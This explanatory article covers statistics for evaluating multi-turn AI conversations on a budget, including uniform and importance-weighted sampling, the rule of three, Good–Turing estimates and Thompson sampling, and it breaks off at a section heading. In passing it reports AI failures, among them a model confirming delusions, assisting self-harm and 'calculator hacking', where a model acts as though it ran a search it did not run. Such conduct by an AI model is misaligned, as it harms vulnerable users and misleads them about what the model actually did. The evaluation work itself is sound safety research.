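# Choosing which multi-turn conversations to evaluate on a limited budget: adaptive sampling and importance weighting

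## The sampling problem and what a uniform sample can show

People evaluate a conversational AI system, such as ChatGPT or Claude, to find out how often it behaves badly with users and in what ways. Popular systems hold millions of conversations a day. Nearly all are harmless, but in a very small share the system might confirm a user's delusion or help someone plan self-harm. Examining a conversation carefully takes a trained reader's time or a call to an expensive AI model. Evaluators can't do this for every conversation, so they examine a sample and draw conclusions about the rest.

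The simplest method is uniform sampling, which gives every conversation the same chance of selection. It is easy to analyse, but when failures are rare, most of the budget goes to conversations without any. Importance weighting and adaptive sampling are meant to use the budget better. Importance weighting selects some conversations more often than others, then weights the results to correct for this. Adaptive sampling uses the results so far to choose which conversations to examine next. Whether either is worth the extra work depends on how much a uniform sample of the same size would have shown.

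### Conversations, failures and the target distribution

A *turn* is one message from a real or simulated user and the AI system's reply. A *conversation* is a whole exchange of several turns. A conversation is a *failure* if the risky behaviour under study occurs anywhere in it, and the *judge*, a person or a model, decides whether it does. The *budget* is the evaluator's total limit, counted in judged conversations, generated turns or money.

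The unit is the whole conversation because some risks are invisible in a single turn. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) gives the example of a request that looks ordinary alone but means something else after earlier signs of distress. The same post describes risks that emerge only across several of a user's conversations, which a judge who reads one conversation at a time will miss. Published rates do not always use this unit. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports rates per 100,000 assistant turns for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in real use: 3.7 for unsafe assistance with self-harm, 32.1 for encouraging emotional reliance and 110.2 for disallowed sexual content. The rate per conversation will usually be higher because a long conversation contains many turns, but converting between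 the two requires knowing how failures cluster within conversations.

The *target distribution* is the distribution of conversations about which the evaluator wants to make a claim, for instance last month's real use. The *failure rate*, p, is the probability that a conversation from the target distribution is a failure. Longjohn, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, write the judge as a function b that equals 1 when an output has the property of interest and 0 otherwise, so that the probability of the behaviour is the average value of b. They apply this to single prompts. For conversations the definition is the same, with the average running over the target distribution:

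p = E[b(C)], where C is a random conversation from the target distribution.

A change in the judge can therefore change the measured rate even if the conversations stay the same. Measured nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11%, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attribute the apparent rise to better reviewer training and workflows.

Choosing a target distribution means deciding how much each conversation counts. The same logs give different failure rates depending on whether every conversation, user or turn counts equally. Facebook made a similar choice when it decided to measure harmful content by views instead of posts, so a post with a million views is a million times as likely to be sampled as a post with one.

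A sample from a distribution other than the target may reveal nothing about the target. Kaur (2026) shows this with an example in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Suppose all the harm lies in one region of possible inputs, and test inputs almost never fall in that region but real users' inputs almost always do. A test of any size can then find no harm even though nearly every real use is harmful. Drawing conclusions about real use from the test therefore requires an argument that connects the two distributions, which a larger sample does not provide.

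### Logged conversations and generated ones

An evaluator may be judging conversations with real users that already exist in a developer's logs, so the main cost is the judge. The evaluator can sample from the full list of conversations and can run a cheap program over all of them before paying for any careful judgement. However, the evaluator cannot learn from the logs how a new system would have behaved.

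For that, the evaluator has to generate conversations, usually with a second AI model playing the user. Every turn costs money, and the evaluator has to decide how long each conversation should run. The evaluator also invents the simulated users, which makes it much harder to determine how they relate to the target distribution.

Williams and colleagues sampled user turns uniformly from ChatGPT logs, kept each conversation up to the sampled message, and had the new model write the next reply. They used these replies to forecast how often behaviors would occur in real use, and one forecast was far too low. "Calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search, occurred 1.7 times per 100,000 turns in the simulation and 35.2 times in real use. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between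 the simulated environment and the real one. A standard error measures only sampling variation, so it would not have revealed this problem.

### Three goals for one budget

Evaluators want at least three things from the same budget. One is an estimate of the failure rate, for a safety report or a release decision. Another is a large number of failures, which engineers can use to train the system or test a fix. A third is a wide range of kinds of failure, because nobody works on a problem until someone has seen it. An evaluation's *behaviour coverage* is the share of distinct kinds of failure that appear in it at least once.

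Engineers who test aircraft and self-driving cars faced this problem earlier. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes falsification (finding any failure), finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Methods that suit one task can do badly at another. According to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most likely or the most severe, and leave the rest of the space unexplored. An evaluator who searched for bad conversations the same way could collect a hundred failures that are all versions of the same one.

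### How rare the events are

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have a conversation with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. For possible signs of psychosis or mania, the estimates are 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages. Failures in these conversations must be rarer still, because a failure also requires ChatGPT to respond badly. OpenAI warns that at such low rates, small differences in measurement can change the reported numbers significantly.

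The same post reports that an updated GPT-5 model complied with OpenAI's desired behaviour in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide. OpenAI picked those conversations because they were likely to go wrong, so, as it points out, the remaining 9% does not estimate how often ChatGPT fails in real use.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparable per-conversation figure for Anthropic's Claude. In 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025, it found severe potential for "reality distortion" in 0.076%, for example where Claude confirmed a user's delusional beliefs. A uniform sample of 1,000 of those conversations would have had a 47% chance of containing no such case.

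### The estimate, its standard error and the rule of three

Suppose the evaluator draws n conversations uniformly at random and the judge finds k failures. The estimate of the failure rate is the sample mean,

p̂ = k/n,

which is unbiased: over many repeated samples it averages out to p. Its standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n),

and in practice the evaluator puts p̂ in place of the unknown p. When p is small, the standard error as a fraction of p is close to 1/√(np), and np is just the number of failures that the evaluator can expect to find. The relative precision therefore depends almost entirely on how many failures turn up. Ten expected failures give a relative standard error of about 32%, and getting it down to 10% takes a hundred.

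The textbook 95% interval, p̂ ± 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable when samples are small or failures are rare. *Interval coverage*, which is how often an interval contains the true value, should be 95% for a 95% interval. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated samples of fewer than 50 texts with proportions close to 1 and found coverage often below 90% and sometimes 60% or less. By symmetry, the same holds for proportions close to 0. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against intervals based on the central limit theorem, including the textbook one, for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred items. With rare failures, even a thousand items can be too few. One failure in 1,000 gives a textbook interval from −0.10% to 0.30%, which includes impossible negative failure rates. The Clopper–Pearson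 interval, which uses exact binomial probabilities, runs from about 0.003% to 0.56%.

When k is zero the textbook formula collapses altogether, since it gives a standard error of zero and implies that the evaluator is certain. A better approach is to find the highest failure rate that a clean sample leaves plausible. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving gives

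p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients. Applied to AI, no harmful outputs from 520 test prompts gives an upper bound of 0.57%, by Kaur's calculation. That is a legitimate finding but a weak one. A system with a true rate of 0.1% would pass such a test 59% of the time, and bringing the bound down to 0.01% would take about 30,000 clean draws.

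Meta applies the same thinking to Facebook and Instagram. For more common violations, it publishes a range. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) estimates that 0.07–0.08% of Facebook views in the second quarter of 2026 contained adult nudity or sexual activity. For very rare violations, reviewers often find too few cases to support a range, so Meta reports only a 95% upper limit, according to *Prevalence*, its page explaining the method. The page gives the example of a 0.04% limit for terrorist propaganda, which means no more than 4 in every 10,000 views, without estimating how far below that the true rate is. To support that limit, a uniform sample would need 7,500 views with no violations. The nudity range, taken at face value, would need more than a million labelled views. For certain violation types, however, Meta samples more heavily where violations are more likely, partly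 to reduce this uncertainty.

The rule of three also assumes that someone would notice a single failure in the sample. This is reasonable when the judge is looking for a known behaviour, but optimistic when the behaviour is new. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would recognise a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred at least ten times in the sample, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds at once. Under these assumptions, with about 700,000 sampled items, the lowest rate they could expect to detect was 0.0029%, nearly seven times what the rule of three would give.

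### A worked population

To compare designs numerically, suppose a developer has logged 100,000 conversations, of which 164 are failures. The evaluator does not know this, but has a *risk score* for every conversation. The score predicts how likely the conversation is to be a failure, takes little compute, and is available before judging. The risk score splits the log into three *groups* (statisticians call them strata).

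| Group | Conversations | Failure rate | Failures | Share of all failures | Expected conversations in 1,000 uniform draws | Expected failures in 1,000 uniform draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95,000 | 0.02% | 19 | 12% | 950 | 0.19 |
| Medium | 4,500 | 1% | 45 | 27% | 45 | 0.45 |
| High | 500 | 20% | 100 | 61% | 5 | 1.00 |
| All | 100,000 | 0.164% | 164 | 100% | 1,000 | 1.64 |

Risk is also concentrated in real conversations, though probably less neatly than in the invented groups. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, their general term for distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions, in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all use. They also used something close to a risk score. A small model removed the conversations that looked irrelevant,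 and a larger one judged the rest. In their validation, the small model kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations, so it discarded at least one in ten. Those discarded conversations correspond to the 19 failures in the low group of the invented example.

Suppose the budget covers 1,000 judged conversations and the evaluator draws them uniformly. The expected number of failures is 1.64. The standard error is √(0.00164 × 0.99836/1,000), or 0.128 percentage points, which is 78% of the true failure rate. By chance alone, 19% of such samples contain no failures, and the evaluator can report only an upper bound of 0.3%. Another 32% contain one failure, which gives an estimate of 0.1%. In 8% there are four or more, and the estimate is at least 0.4%, well over twice the true rate. To bring the standard error down to a tenth of the failure rate, the evaluator would have to judge about 38,000 conversations,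 more than a third of the log.

As the table shows, on average 950 of the 1,000 judgements fall in the low group, which holds 12% of the failures, and only five fall in the high group, which holds 61%. Judging all 500 conversations in the high group would find 100 failures with half of the judgements, but it would miss the other 64, along with any kind of failure that occurs only among them. The resulting 20% failure rate would also be about 120 times too high as an estimate for the whole log.

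### Conversations from the same user

The standard error above assumes that draws are independent, but conversations by the same user tend to resemble each other. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) ran automatic classifiers for emotional use over the conversations of about 6,000 heavy users. Most of these users rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers, while a small number triggered them in more than half of their conversations. If failures are also concentrated in a few users, five conversations by one person provide less information about the failure rate than five by different people.

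The *design effect* measures the loss. Anglin gives the standard definition, from the survey statistician Leslie Kish, as the variance under the actual design divided by the variance of a simple random sample of the same size. With m conversations from each user and a correlation r between the outcomes of any two conversations by the same user, it is approximately

1 + (m − 1)r.

With 200 users, five conversations each, and r = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8. Dividing 1,000 by 1.8 gives an *effective sample size* of about 556, the number of independent, equally weighted conversations that would give the same precision. In the worked population, the standard error would grow by a factor of √1.8, from 0.128 to 0.172 percentage points. A correlation of 0.2 is strong for rare events, because once one of a user's conversations has failed, each of the others has about a 20% chance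 of failing, compared with 0.164% for a conversation picked at random.

If the claim concerns only the 100,000 logged conversations and the evaluator drew them uniformly, the ordinary standard error is correct, however similar each user's conversations are. The design effect matters when the evaluator picks users first and then takes several conversations from each, or when the claim extends to people outside the log and a few users supply much of the sample. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) has an extreme case, with 202 conversations from only four users. Of 67 associations that looked significant in the pooled data, 35 remained significant when the authors treated conversations as the independent units, and 26 when they treated users as the independent units. They acknowledge that with four users even the second figure is only a rough check.

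In generated conversations, the starting prompt or scenario replaces the user as the cluster. Kaur discusses a test Anthropic reported for its Claude 2 model, with 328 prompts and five responses to each. Four prompts produced at least one response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. That gives a failure rate per prompt, but the published numbers are not enough to calculate the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience. When the evaluator has the full data, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate the correlation within each cluster from the results. They do not help when a sample contains no failures, because there is no variation to estimate from. Clustering makes such a sample more likely at any given failure rate, so the 3/n upper bound is too low.

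### What importance weighting and adaptive sampling change

*Importance weighting* gives conversations different chances of selection, then corrects for those differences when computing the failure rate. For example, the evaluator might sample the high group at 50 times the rate of a uniform sample and count each of those conversations as one-fiftieth of a conversation. This spends more of the budget where failures are likely without distorting the estimated failure rate. The evaluator can set all the sampling rates before the judge reads any conversations.

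In *adaptive sampling*, the evaluator judges a few conversations and uses the results to decide which to judge next. Longjohn and colleagues do this with prompts, choosing which one to run again based on what is still uncertain after the earlier outputs. This procedure does not correct the estimate by itself. An evaluator who keeps returning to the topics where failures have appeared, and then reports the plain share of failures among all the conversations judged, will usually report a rate that is too high.

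A design can combine adaptive sampling with importance weighting. The evaluator uses the results so far to set the sampling rates for the next batch, records each conversation's probability of selection, and divides its result by that probability in the final estimate. For the rarest events, some departure from uniform sampling is hard to avoid. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a uniform sample of 1 million. For such cases, Williams and colleagues suggest deliberately skewing the sample towards misbehaviour and then correcting for the skew.

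## Finding more failures and more kinds of failure

An evaluator who wants to find many failures, or many kinds of failure, does not need a sample that resembles real use. These two aims can conflict, because the most efficient way to find another failure is often to test conversations similar to the last one that failed.

### How behaviour coverage grows with the sample

Suppose there are K kinds of failure, and a conversation from the target distribution is a failure of kind k with probability p_k. One random conversation misses kind k with probability 1 − p_k. All n conversations in a uniform sample miss it with probability (1 − p_k)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − p_k)ⁿ. Adding these chances over all the kinds gives

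expected number of kinds seen = Σₖ [1 − (1 − p_k)ⁿ],

and dividing by K gives the expected behaviour coverage. The table works this out for four invented kinds, each ten times rarer than the one above it.

| Rate of the kind | 100 draws | 1,000 draws | 2,000 draws | 10,000 draws | 100,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | >99% | >99% | >99% | >99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 63% | 86% | >99% | >99% |
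| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 18% | 63% | >99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 2% | 10% | 63% |
| Expected kinds seen | 0.7 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| Expected behaviour coverage | 19% | 43% | 52% | 68% | 91% |

The first 1,000 draws find 1.7 kinds of failure on average, and the next 1,000 add only 0.3. The number of failures doubles from about 11 to about 22, but nine in ten belong to the most common kind.

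Returns diminish because the common kinds turn up early and leave only rare ones to discover. After n draws, the chance that the next conversation shows a new kind is, on average,

Σₖ p_k(1 − p_k)ⁿ.

In the example, the chance that the next draw finds a new kind of failure starts at 1 in 90 and falls to about 1 in 2,100 after 1,000 draws. From then on, each tenfold increase in the budget yields roughly one more kind.

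Behaviour coverage depends on how the evaluator sorts failures into kinds. It stays close to zero if every failure counts as its own kind, and reaches 100% with the first failure found if all failures count as one kind. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), a paper on the risks of deploying machine-learning systems, describes the same trade-off, in which finer categories capture more of the relevant variation but leave fewer examples in each. To compare behaviour coverage between two evaluations, an evaluator therefore has to fix the list of kinds, or at least the rule for telling them apart, before starting.

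### Estimating what is still unseen

A real evaluator knows neither K nor the rates, so they can't use the formula above to calculate how much is missing. But if many kinds of failure have appeared only once in the sample, there are probably others that have not appeared yet. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed this reasoning while working on German Enigma ciphers in the Second World War.

The chance that kind k appears exactly once in n draws is n·p_k(1 − p_k)ⁿ⁻¹. Summing over the kinds and dividing by n gives Σₖ p_k(1 − p_k)ⁿ⁻¹, which is almost the same as the chance that the next conversation shows a new kind. The *Good–Turing estimate* of that chance is therefore

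(number of kinds that appeared exactly once) / n.

*Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice* (Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier, 2012) gives a short proof that the estimate is too high on average, by at most 1/n.

Say a uniform sample of 10,000 conversations contains 12 failures of six kinds, which appeared five, two, two, one, one and one times. Three kinds appeared only once, so an estimated 3 in 10,000 conversations from the target distribution, or about one in 3,300, would be failures of a kind the evaluator has never seen.

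The same counts give a rough estimate of how many kinds are missing. The Chao1 estimator, which ecologists use for animal species, squares the number of kinds that appeared once and divides by twice the number that appeared twice. Here that is 9/4, or about two unseen kinds, which would put behaviour coverage at roughly 73%. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018), which treats software testing as a search for species, recommends reading such figures only as lower bounds on the total. The counts cannot reveal kinds that occur only in conversations the sampling leaves out.

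The Good–Toulmin estimate, which *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) lists alongside Good–Turing, predicts how many new kinds of failure a larger sample would add. For a doubled sample, it is the number of kinds that appeared once, minus the number that appeared twice, plus the number that appeared three times, and so on. In the example this is 3 − 2 + 0 − 0 + 1, or two new kinds for another 10,000 judgements. Predictions much beyond a doubling are unreliable.

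With counts this small, all three estimates are noisy. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) proposes the Good–Turing formula as a conservative limit for deciding whether to release software, but the formula is conservative only on average. In the paper's simulation of 20 equally common defects and 25 user encounters, the estimate was at least as high as the true probability in only 53% of samples.

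Bubeck and colleagues also derive an upper limit that holds with a stated probability whatever the rates are, but it is far too loose for rare failures. In the example, the 95% version would allow unseen kinds to make up about 5% of conversations. Unseen kinds cannot be more common than failures as a whole, so the upper end of a confidence interval for the failure rate gives a much tighter limit. With 12 failures in 10,000 conversations, the Clopper–Pearson interval ends at about 0.21%.

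#### Why the estimate fails after targeted selection

The Good–Turing argument uses the same p_k for the conversations already judged and for the next one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) formally states the condition that the draws must be independent and come from the distribution the evaluator wants to make a claim about. Targeted selection breaks this condition. If an evaluator judges 1,000 conversations about self-harm and every kind of failure they find appears at least twice, the estimate is zero. This is some evidence that few new kinds remain among conversations about self-harm, but no evidence about conversations on medication or money.

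Software testers have the same difficulty with *fuzzers*, programs that feed huge numbers of generated inputs to other software. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out that the formula applied to a fuzzer gives the chance that the fuzzer will find something new, which can be very different from the chance that a user will. They also warn against applying it to public bug archives, where most defects have a single entry no matter how many people encountered them. An evaluation team that discards near-duplicate failures before counting creates the same problem, because nearly every kind of failure will then seem to have appeared once.

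Böhme adds the condition that the sampling probabilities must not change much during the search, but adaptive tools change them by design. In one of his examples, an adaptive fuzzer ran for a week on an image-processing program. Shortly before the sixth hour, the number of distinct execution paths seemed to be levelling off at about 3,000. Then the fuzzer reached a new area, and by the end of the week it had found 5,392. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) makes the general point that a discovery curve can slow down without being near its end. An adaptive evaluation that has stopped finding new kinds of failure may have exhausted only the region it has been searching.

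### More conversations or more repeats

When the evaluator generates conversations, it must also choose how to divide the budget between *breadth* (many different openings) and *depth* (many runs of each opening). AI systems usually produce their replies partly at random, so the same opening message can lead to a failure in one run and a harmless conversation in the next.

An opening that fails with probability q in each run will fail at least once in r runs with probability 1 − (1 − q)ʳ. For q = 2%, this is 10% after five runs and 95% after 150. Each extra run adds less to this probability than the one before, so if obtaining new openings uses none of the budget, running new openings finds more that can fail than repeating old ones. Suppose one opening in ten fails 10% of the time and the others never fail. Running 1,000 openings once each produces ten failures on average, from ten different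 openings. Running 100 openings ten times each produces the same average number of failures, but from only 6.5 openings on average. Repeated failures from the same opening are also likely to be of the same kind.

Running each opening many times makes more sense when good openings are scarce or expensive, such as when experts write them by hand, or when the evaluator has to vouch for the model's behavior on particular openings. For example, a developer who has fixed a dangerous reply to one request wants to know whether the problem will come back in a hundred runs of that request.

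#### Failures that five runs do not show

*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026), a study of single prompts, shows how much a few runs can miss. Broadwater and Broadwater tested two small open-weight models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B, on the 5,694 prompts of AIRBench, a collection of risky requests organised by policy category. Each model answered every prompt five times and then, in a separate experiment, 150 times.

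| | Qwen, 5 runs | Qwen, 150 runs | Gemma, 5 runs | Gemma, 150 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of responses that were unsafe | 7.50% | 7.54% | 0.63% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with at least one unsafe response | 771 | 1,554 | 84 | 290 |

The share of unsafe responses barely changed after the first five runs, because five runs of each of 5,694 prompts are already a large sample for estimating an average. But the number of prompts that had failed at least once doubled for Qwen and more than tripled for Gemma. Five runs were therefore enough to estimate the average rate on this benchmark, but stopping there would have missed half of the prompts that can fail for Qwen and most of those for Gemma.

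Qwen had no failures on 4,923 prompts in the first five runs, but it failed at least once on 790 of them (16%) in the 150 later runs. Gemma did the same on 214 of 5,610 prompts (3.8%). Broadwater and Broadwater call these hidden failures and ask whether the results of the first five runs could predict which prompts had them.

Broadwater and Broadwater used only the first five runs to train a classifier to predict failure from a prompt's wording and its *embedding*, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The classifier never scored a prompt after training on others with the same intent, so it could not succeed by recognising near-copies. They then ranked the prompts that looked clean by predicted risk and checked the top tenth against the 150 runs.

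For Qwen, the top tenth contained 201 of the 790 hidden failures, or 25.4% (95% interval 23.1–28.2%). For Gemma, it contained 40 of 214, or 18.7% (95% interval 13.4–23.6%). A random tenth would contain 10% on average, so both results are clearly better than chance, though Gemma's is much less precise.

Much simpler rules did nearly as well. One ranks each prompt by its average similarity to the five most similar prompts that had already failed. Another counts how many of the 20 prompts most similar to a given prompt had failed.

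| Ranking rule | Qwen: hidden failures in the top tenth | Gemma: hidden failures in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Random (expected) | 79 | 21 |
| Longest prompts first | 65 | 35 |
| Similarity to the five nearest failures | 190 | 36 |
| Share of failures among the 20 nearest prompts | 183 | 39 |
| Classifier on embedding and wording | 201 | 40 |
| Classifier with added metadata and relations between prompts | 198 | 44 |

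Broadwater and Broadwater did not test whether the differences between rules could be due to chance, and gaps of one to four failures for Gemma certainly could be. An evaluator who already has embeddings could reasonably start with a nearest-neighbour rule. Prompt length is a poor substitute, since it helped for Gemma but did worse than random selection for Qwen.

Even the best ranking left about three-quarters of the hidden failures outside the top tenth, so a low score is weak evidence that a prompt is safe. Following up a tenth of the prompts also required many responses. For Qwen, it took 73,950 (493 prompts with 150 runs each), on top of the 28,470 in the first stage. Stopping at a prompt's first failure would avoid some of these runs. A second benchmark, with 313 prompts, had too few hidden failures to draw firm conclusions. Under one setting there were only two, one of which was in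 the top tenth.

These results come from single prompts with single replies and may not carry over to conversations of several turns. In a generated conversation, the simulated user's second message depends on the system's first reply, so two runs with the same opening can soon be about different things. Repeating an opening would then produce more new material than repeating a single prompt does, and the opening alone would probably predict less about where the failures are.

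#### Rankings that depend on the budget

The formula 1 − (1 − q)ʳ also implies that comparisons between *stress tests*, which are procedures designed to provoke failures, can depend on the number of attempts per scenario. For example, one test might always provoke a failure on 30% of scenarios and never on the rest, while another has a 5% chance of provoking one on each attempt at any scenario. With one attempt per scenario, the first test provokes failures on 30% of scenarios and the second on 5%. With 20 attempts, the figures are 30% and 64%.

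Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) observed such reversals in practice in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *MT-JailBench* that rankings of multi-turn stress tests changed substantially once every test had the same budget and judge. A claim that one test finds more failures than another is therefore incomplete without the number of attempts, turns and restarts each was allowed.

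### Thompson sampling across categories

Broadwater and Broadwater moved from a broad first stage to a targeted second stage in one step. An evaluator can also adjust the sampling after every conversation. Concentrating on the category with the most failures so far is productive, but a few unlucky results may have made a better category look worse. *Thompson sampling* is a standard way to handle this dilemma.

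For each category, the evaluator keeps a *Beta distribution*, a curve showing how plausible each possible failure rate is. A category with no results starts at Beta(1, 1), which treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. Every failure adds one to the first number and every clean conversation adds one to the second. Each round then has four steps:

1. Draw one random failure rate from each category's curve.
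2. Pick the category with the highest draw.
3. Run or select a conversation from that category and judge it.
4. Update that category's curve.

Here is an invented example in which the evaluator has judged ten conversations about health, ten about coding and none about relationships.

| Category | Failures | Clean | Curve | Average of the curve | Random draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 2 | 8 | Beta(3, 9) | 25% | 21% |
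| Coding | 0 | 10 | Beta(1, 11) | 8% | 5% |
| Relationships | 0 | 0 | Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 64% |

Relationships has the highest draw, so the next conversation comes from there. If it contains no failure, the curve for relationships becomes Beta(1, 2), with an average of 33%, and the evaluator draws again from all three categories. This time the draws might be 31% for health, 12% for coding and 18% for relationships, so health is next. If that conversation is a failure, the curve for health becomes Beta(4, 9), and health is a little more likely to be chosen in later rounds.

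Because of the randomness, categories with lower estimated failure rates still get chosen sometimes. If health and coding were the only options, the curves in the table would lead to coding being chosen in about 11% of rounds. As more coding conversations turn out to be free of failures, coding's curve narrows around low rates and it is chosen less often.

In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) compared ways of spending an evaluation budget on multi-turn conversations between an AI customer-service agent and a simulated airline customer. They replayed 824 recorded conversations from 70 scenarios in different orders. A conversation counted as a failure if the agent did not complete the task correctly. Before choosing scenarios, they multiplied each one's random draw by an impact score from 1 to 5, to favour scenarios where a mistake would be hard to undo.

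With a budget of 50 conversations, their best version achieved 86% of the highest possible total of failures weighted by impact, compared with 25% for an even spread. It spent 2.8% of the budget on the 24 scenarios that never failed, while the even spread spent 34.2%. Their cost figures imply that the unweighted number of failures only doubled, from about 22 with the even spread to about 44, so much of the improvement came from choosing failures with higher impact scores.

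A rule that usually picked the scenario with the highest observed failure rate times impact, and occasionally picked one at random, already reached 82% without Thompson sampling. Thompson sampling clearly outperformed this rule at 300 and 500 conversations. By 700, when most of the recorded conversations had been used, all the adaptive methods were within a fraction of a percentage point of the maximum.

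Failures were very common in this experiment, and Thompson sampling learns much more slowly when they are rare. After 50 clean conversations, a curve that started at Beta(1, 1) still has an average of 1.9%, far above the real-use rates described in the previous section. Until every category has hundreds or thousands of results, the curves overlap and the rule spreads the budget almost evenly. A better starting curve helps. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury's best version began with a prediction from each scenario's features, such as whether it involved a payment, and it measurably outperformed plain Thompson sampling at budgets of up to 100 conversations.

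Longjohn and colleagues wanted to reduce uncertainty, not collect failures. They found that Thompson sampling did this faster than cycling through the prompts when they compared two models' answers. It had no clear advantage when they measured refusals of harmful requests, because the model refused nearly all the prompts nearly every time, and choosing between categories helps little when they all behave alike.

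### When one kind of failure takes the whole budget

Thompson sampling in its usual form credits the fiftieth failure of one kind as much as the first failure of another. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury acknowledge that finding more failures does not necessarily mean finding more varied ones.

Suppose conversations in category A fail 20% of the time, always in the same way, while conversations in category B fail 2% of the time, in ten equally common ways. Any sampling rule that only maximizes the number of failures found will settle on A. A hundred conversations from A produce about 20 failures of one kind, while a hundred from B produce about two failures, of 1.8 kinds on average. Once the evaluator has seen A's failure a few times, B is the better place to look for new kinds of failure.

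One remedy is to penalize repeated failures of the same kind. The first failure of a kind could earn a full point, the next half a point, the one after that a third, and so on. After 20 failures of A's only kind, another conversation in A is worth 0.2 × 1/21, or about 0.01 points. Another conversation in B is worth nearly 0.02, so the search moves to B. Setting the size of the penalty requires a judgement about how useful repeats are. Engineers who plan to train on the failures may want dozens of each kind, and a severe penalty would steer the search away from those repeats.

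Bubeck and colleagues go further and give credit only for new finds. They were looking for dangerous faults in electrical power systems, where finding a known fault again is useless. For each source of test cases, their rule estimates the chance that the next case will reveal a new fault. It counts the faults from that source that have appeared exactly once across all sources, divides by the number of cases from that source, and adds a bonus for sources with few cases. This is the Good–Turing estimate applied within each source, where the draws do come from a fixed distribution. After 100 conversations from each source, A would score zero before the bonus because its only kind of failure has appeared many times, while B would score 2% because it has two kinds that have appeared once each.

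In a simplified setting, Bubeck and colleagues prove that the rule finds nearly everything in close to the shortest possible time as the problem grows large. But the bonus is a weakness when failures are rare. With the constant from their proof, the bonus would be about 1.08 for both A and B at this point, which is much larger than the difference between zero and 0.02. The rule would therefore split its budget almost evenly for a long time. To avoid this, an evaluator would have to choose a much smaller constant and give up the guarantee.

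A minimum quota is simpler. The evaluator reserves a fixed number of conversations for every category and allocates the rest with the adaptive rule. This protects against abandoning a category after a few clean results, and nobody has to sort failures into kinds during the search. However, the quota must be large enough for the failure rates involved. Ten conversations in a category that fails 1% of the time will show at least one failure only about 10% of the time. Research on software testing also suggests that the benefit may be modest. According to Böhme, early experiments found that testing every part of a program's input space at least once did only slightly better than random testing, and later studies mostly agreed.

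### Spending 1,000 judgements to find failures

In the worked population, an evaluator who only wants to find failures does best to judge all 500 conversations in the high group and use the other 500 judgements on the medium group. This finds 100 + 5 = 105 failures on average, compared with 1.64 for a uniform sample of the same size. It would be a poor way to estimate the overall failure rate, because none of the 95,000 conversations in the low group are judged.

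The evaluator could move 200 judgements from the medium group's share to the low group, to look for kinds of failure that occur only there.

| Allocation of 1,000 judgements | Expected failures found | Chance of seeing any failure from the low group |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.64 | 17% |
| 500 high, 500 medium | 105 | 0% |
| 500 high, 300 medium, 200 low | 103 | 4% |

The reserve reduces the number of failures found by only two, but it has little benefit because, at a failure rate of 0.02%, 200 draws from the low group contain 0.04 failures on average. The uniform sample does better on this one measure because it uses about 950 judgements in that group.

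By the rule of three, a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure from the low group requires 3/0.0002, or about 15,000, judgements. Because the log is finite, the exact number is nearer 14,000 if the evaluator never judges the same conversation twice, but either figure is far beyond the budget. Ranking the conversations within the low group would help somewhat. If the ranking worked as well as Broadwater and Broadwater's did for Qwen, 200 judgements in the top tenth of the low group would find 0.1 failures on average instead of 0.04.

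## Sampling logged conversations unevenly and weighting the results

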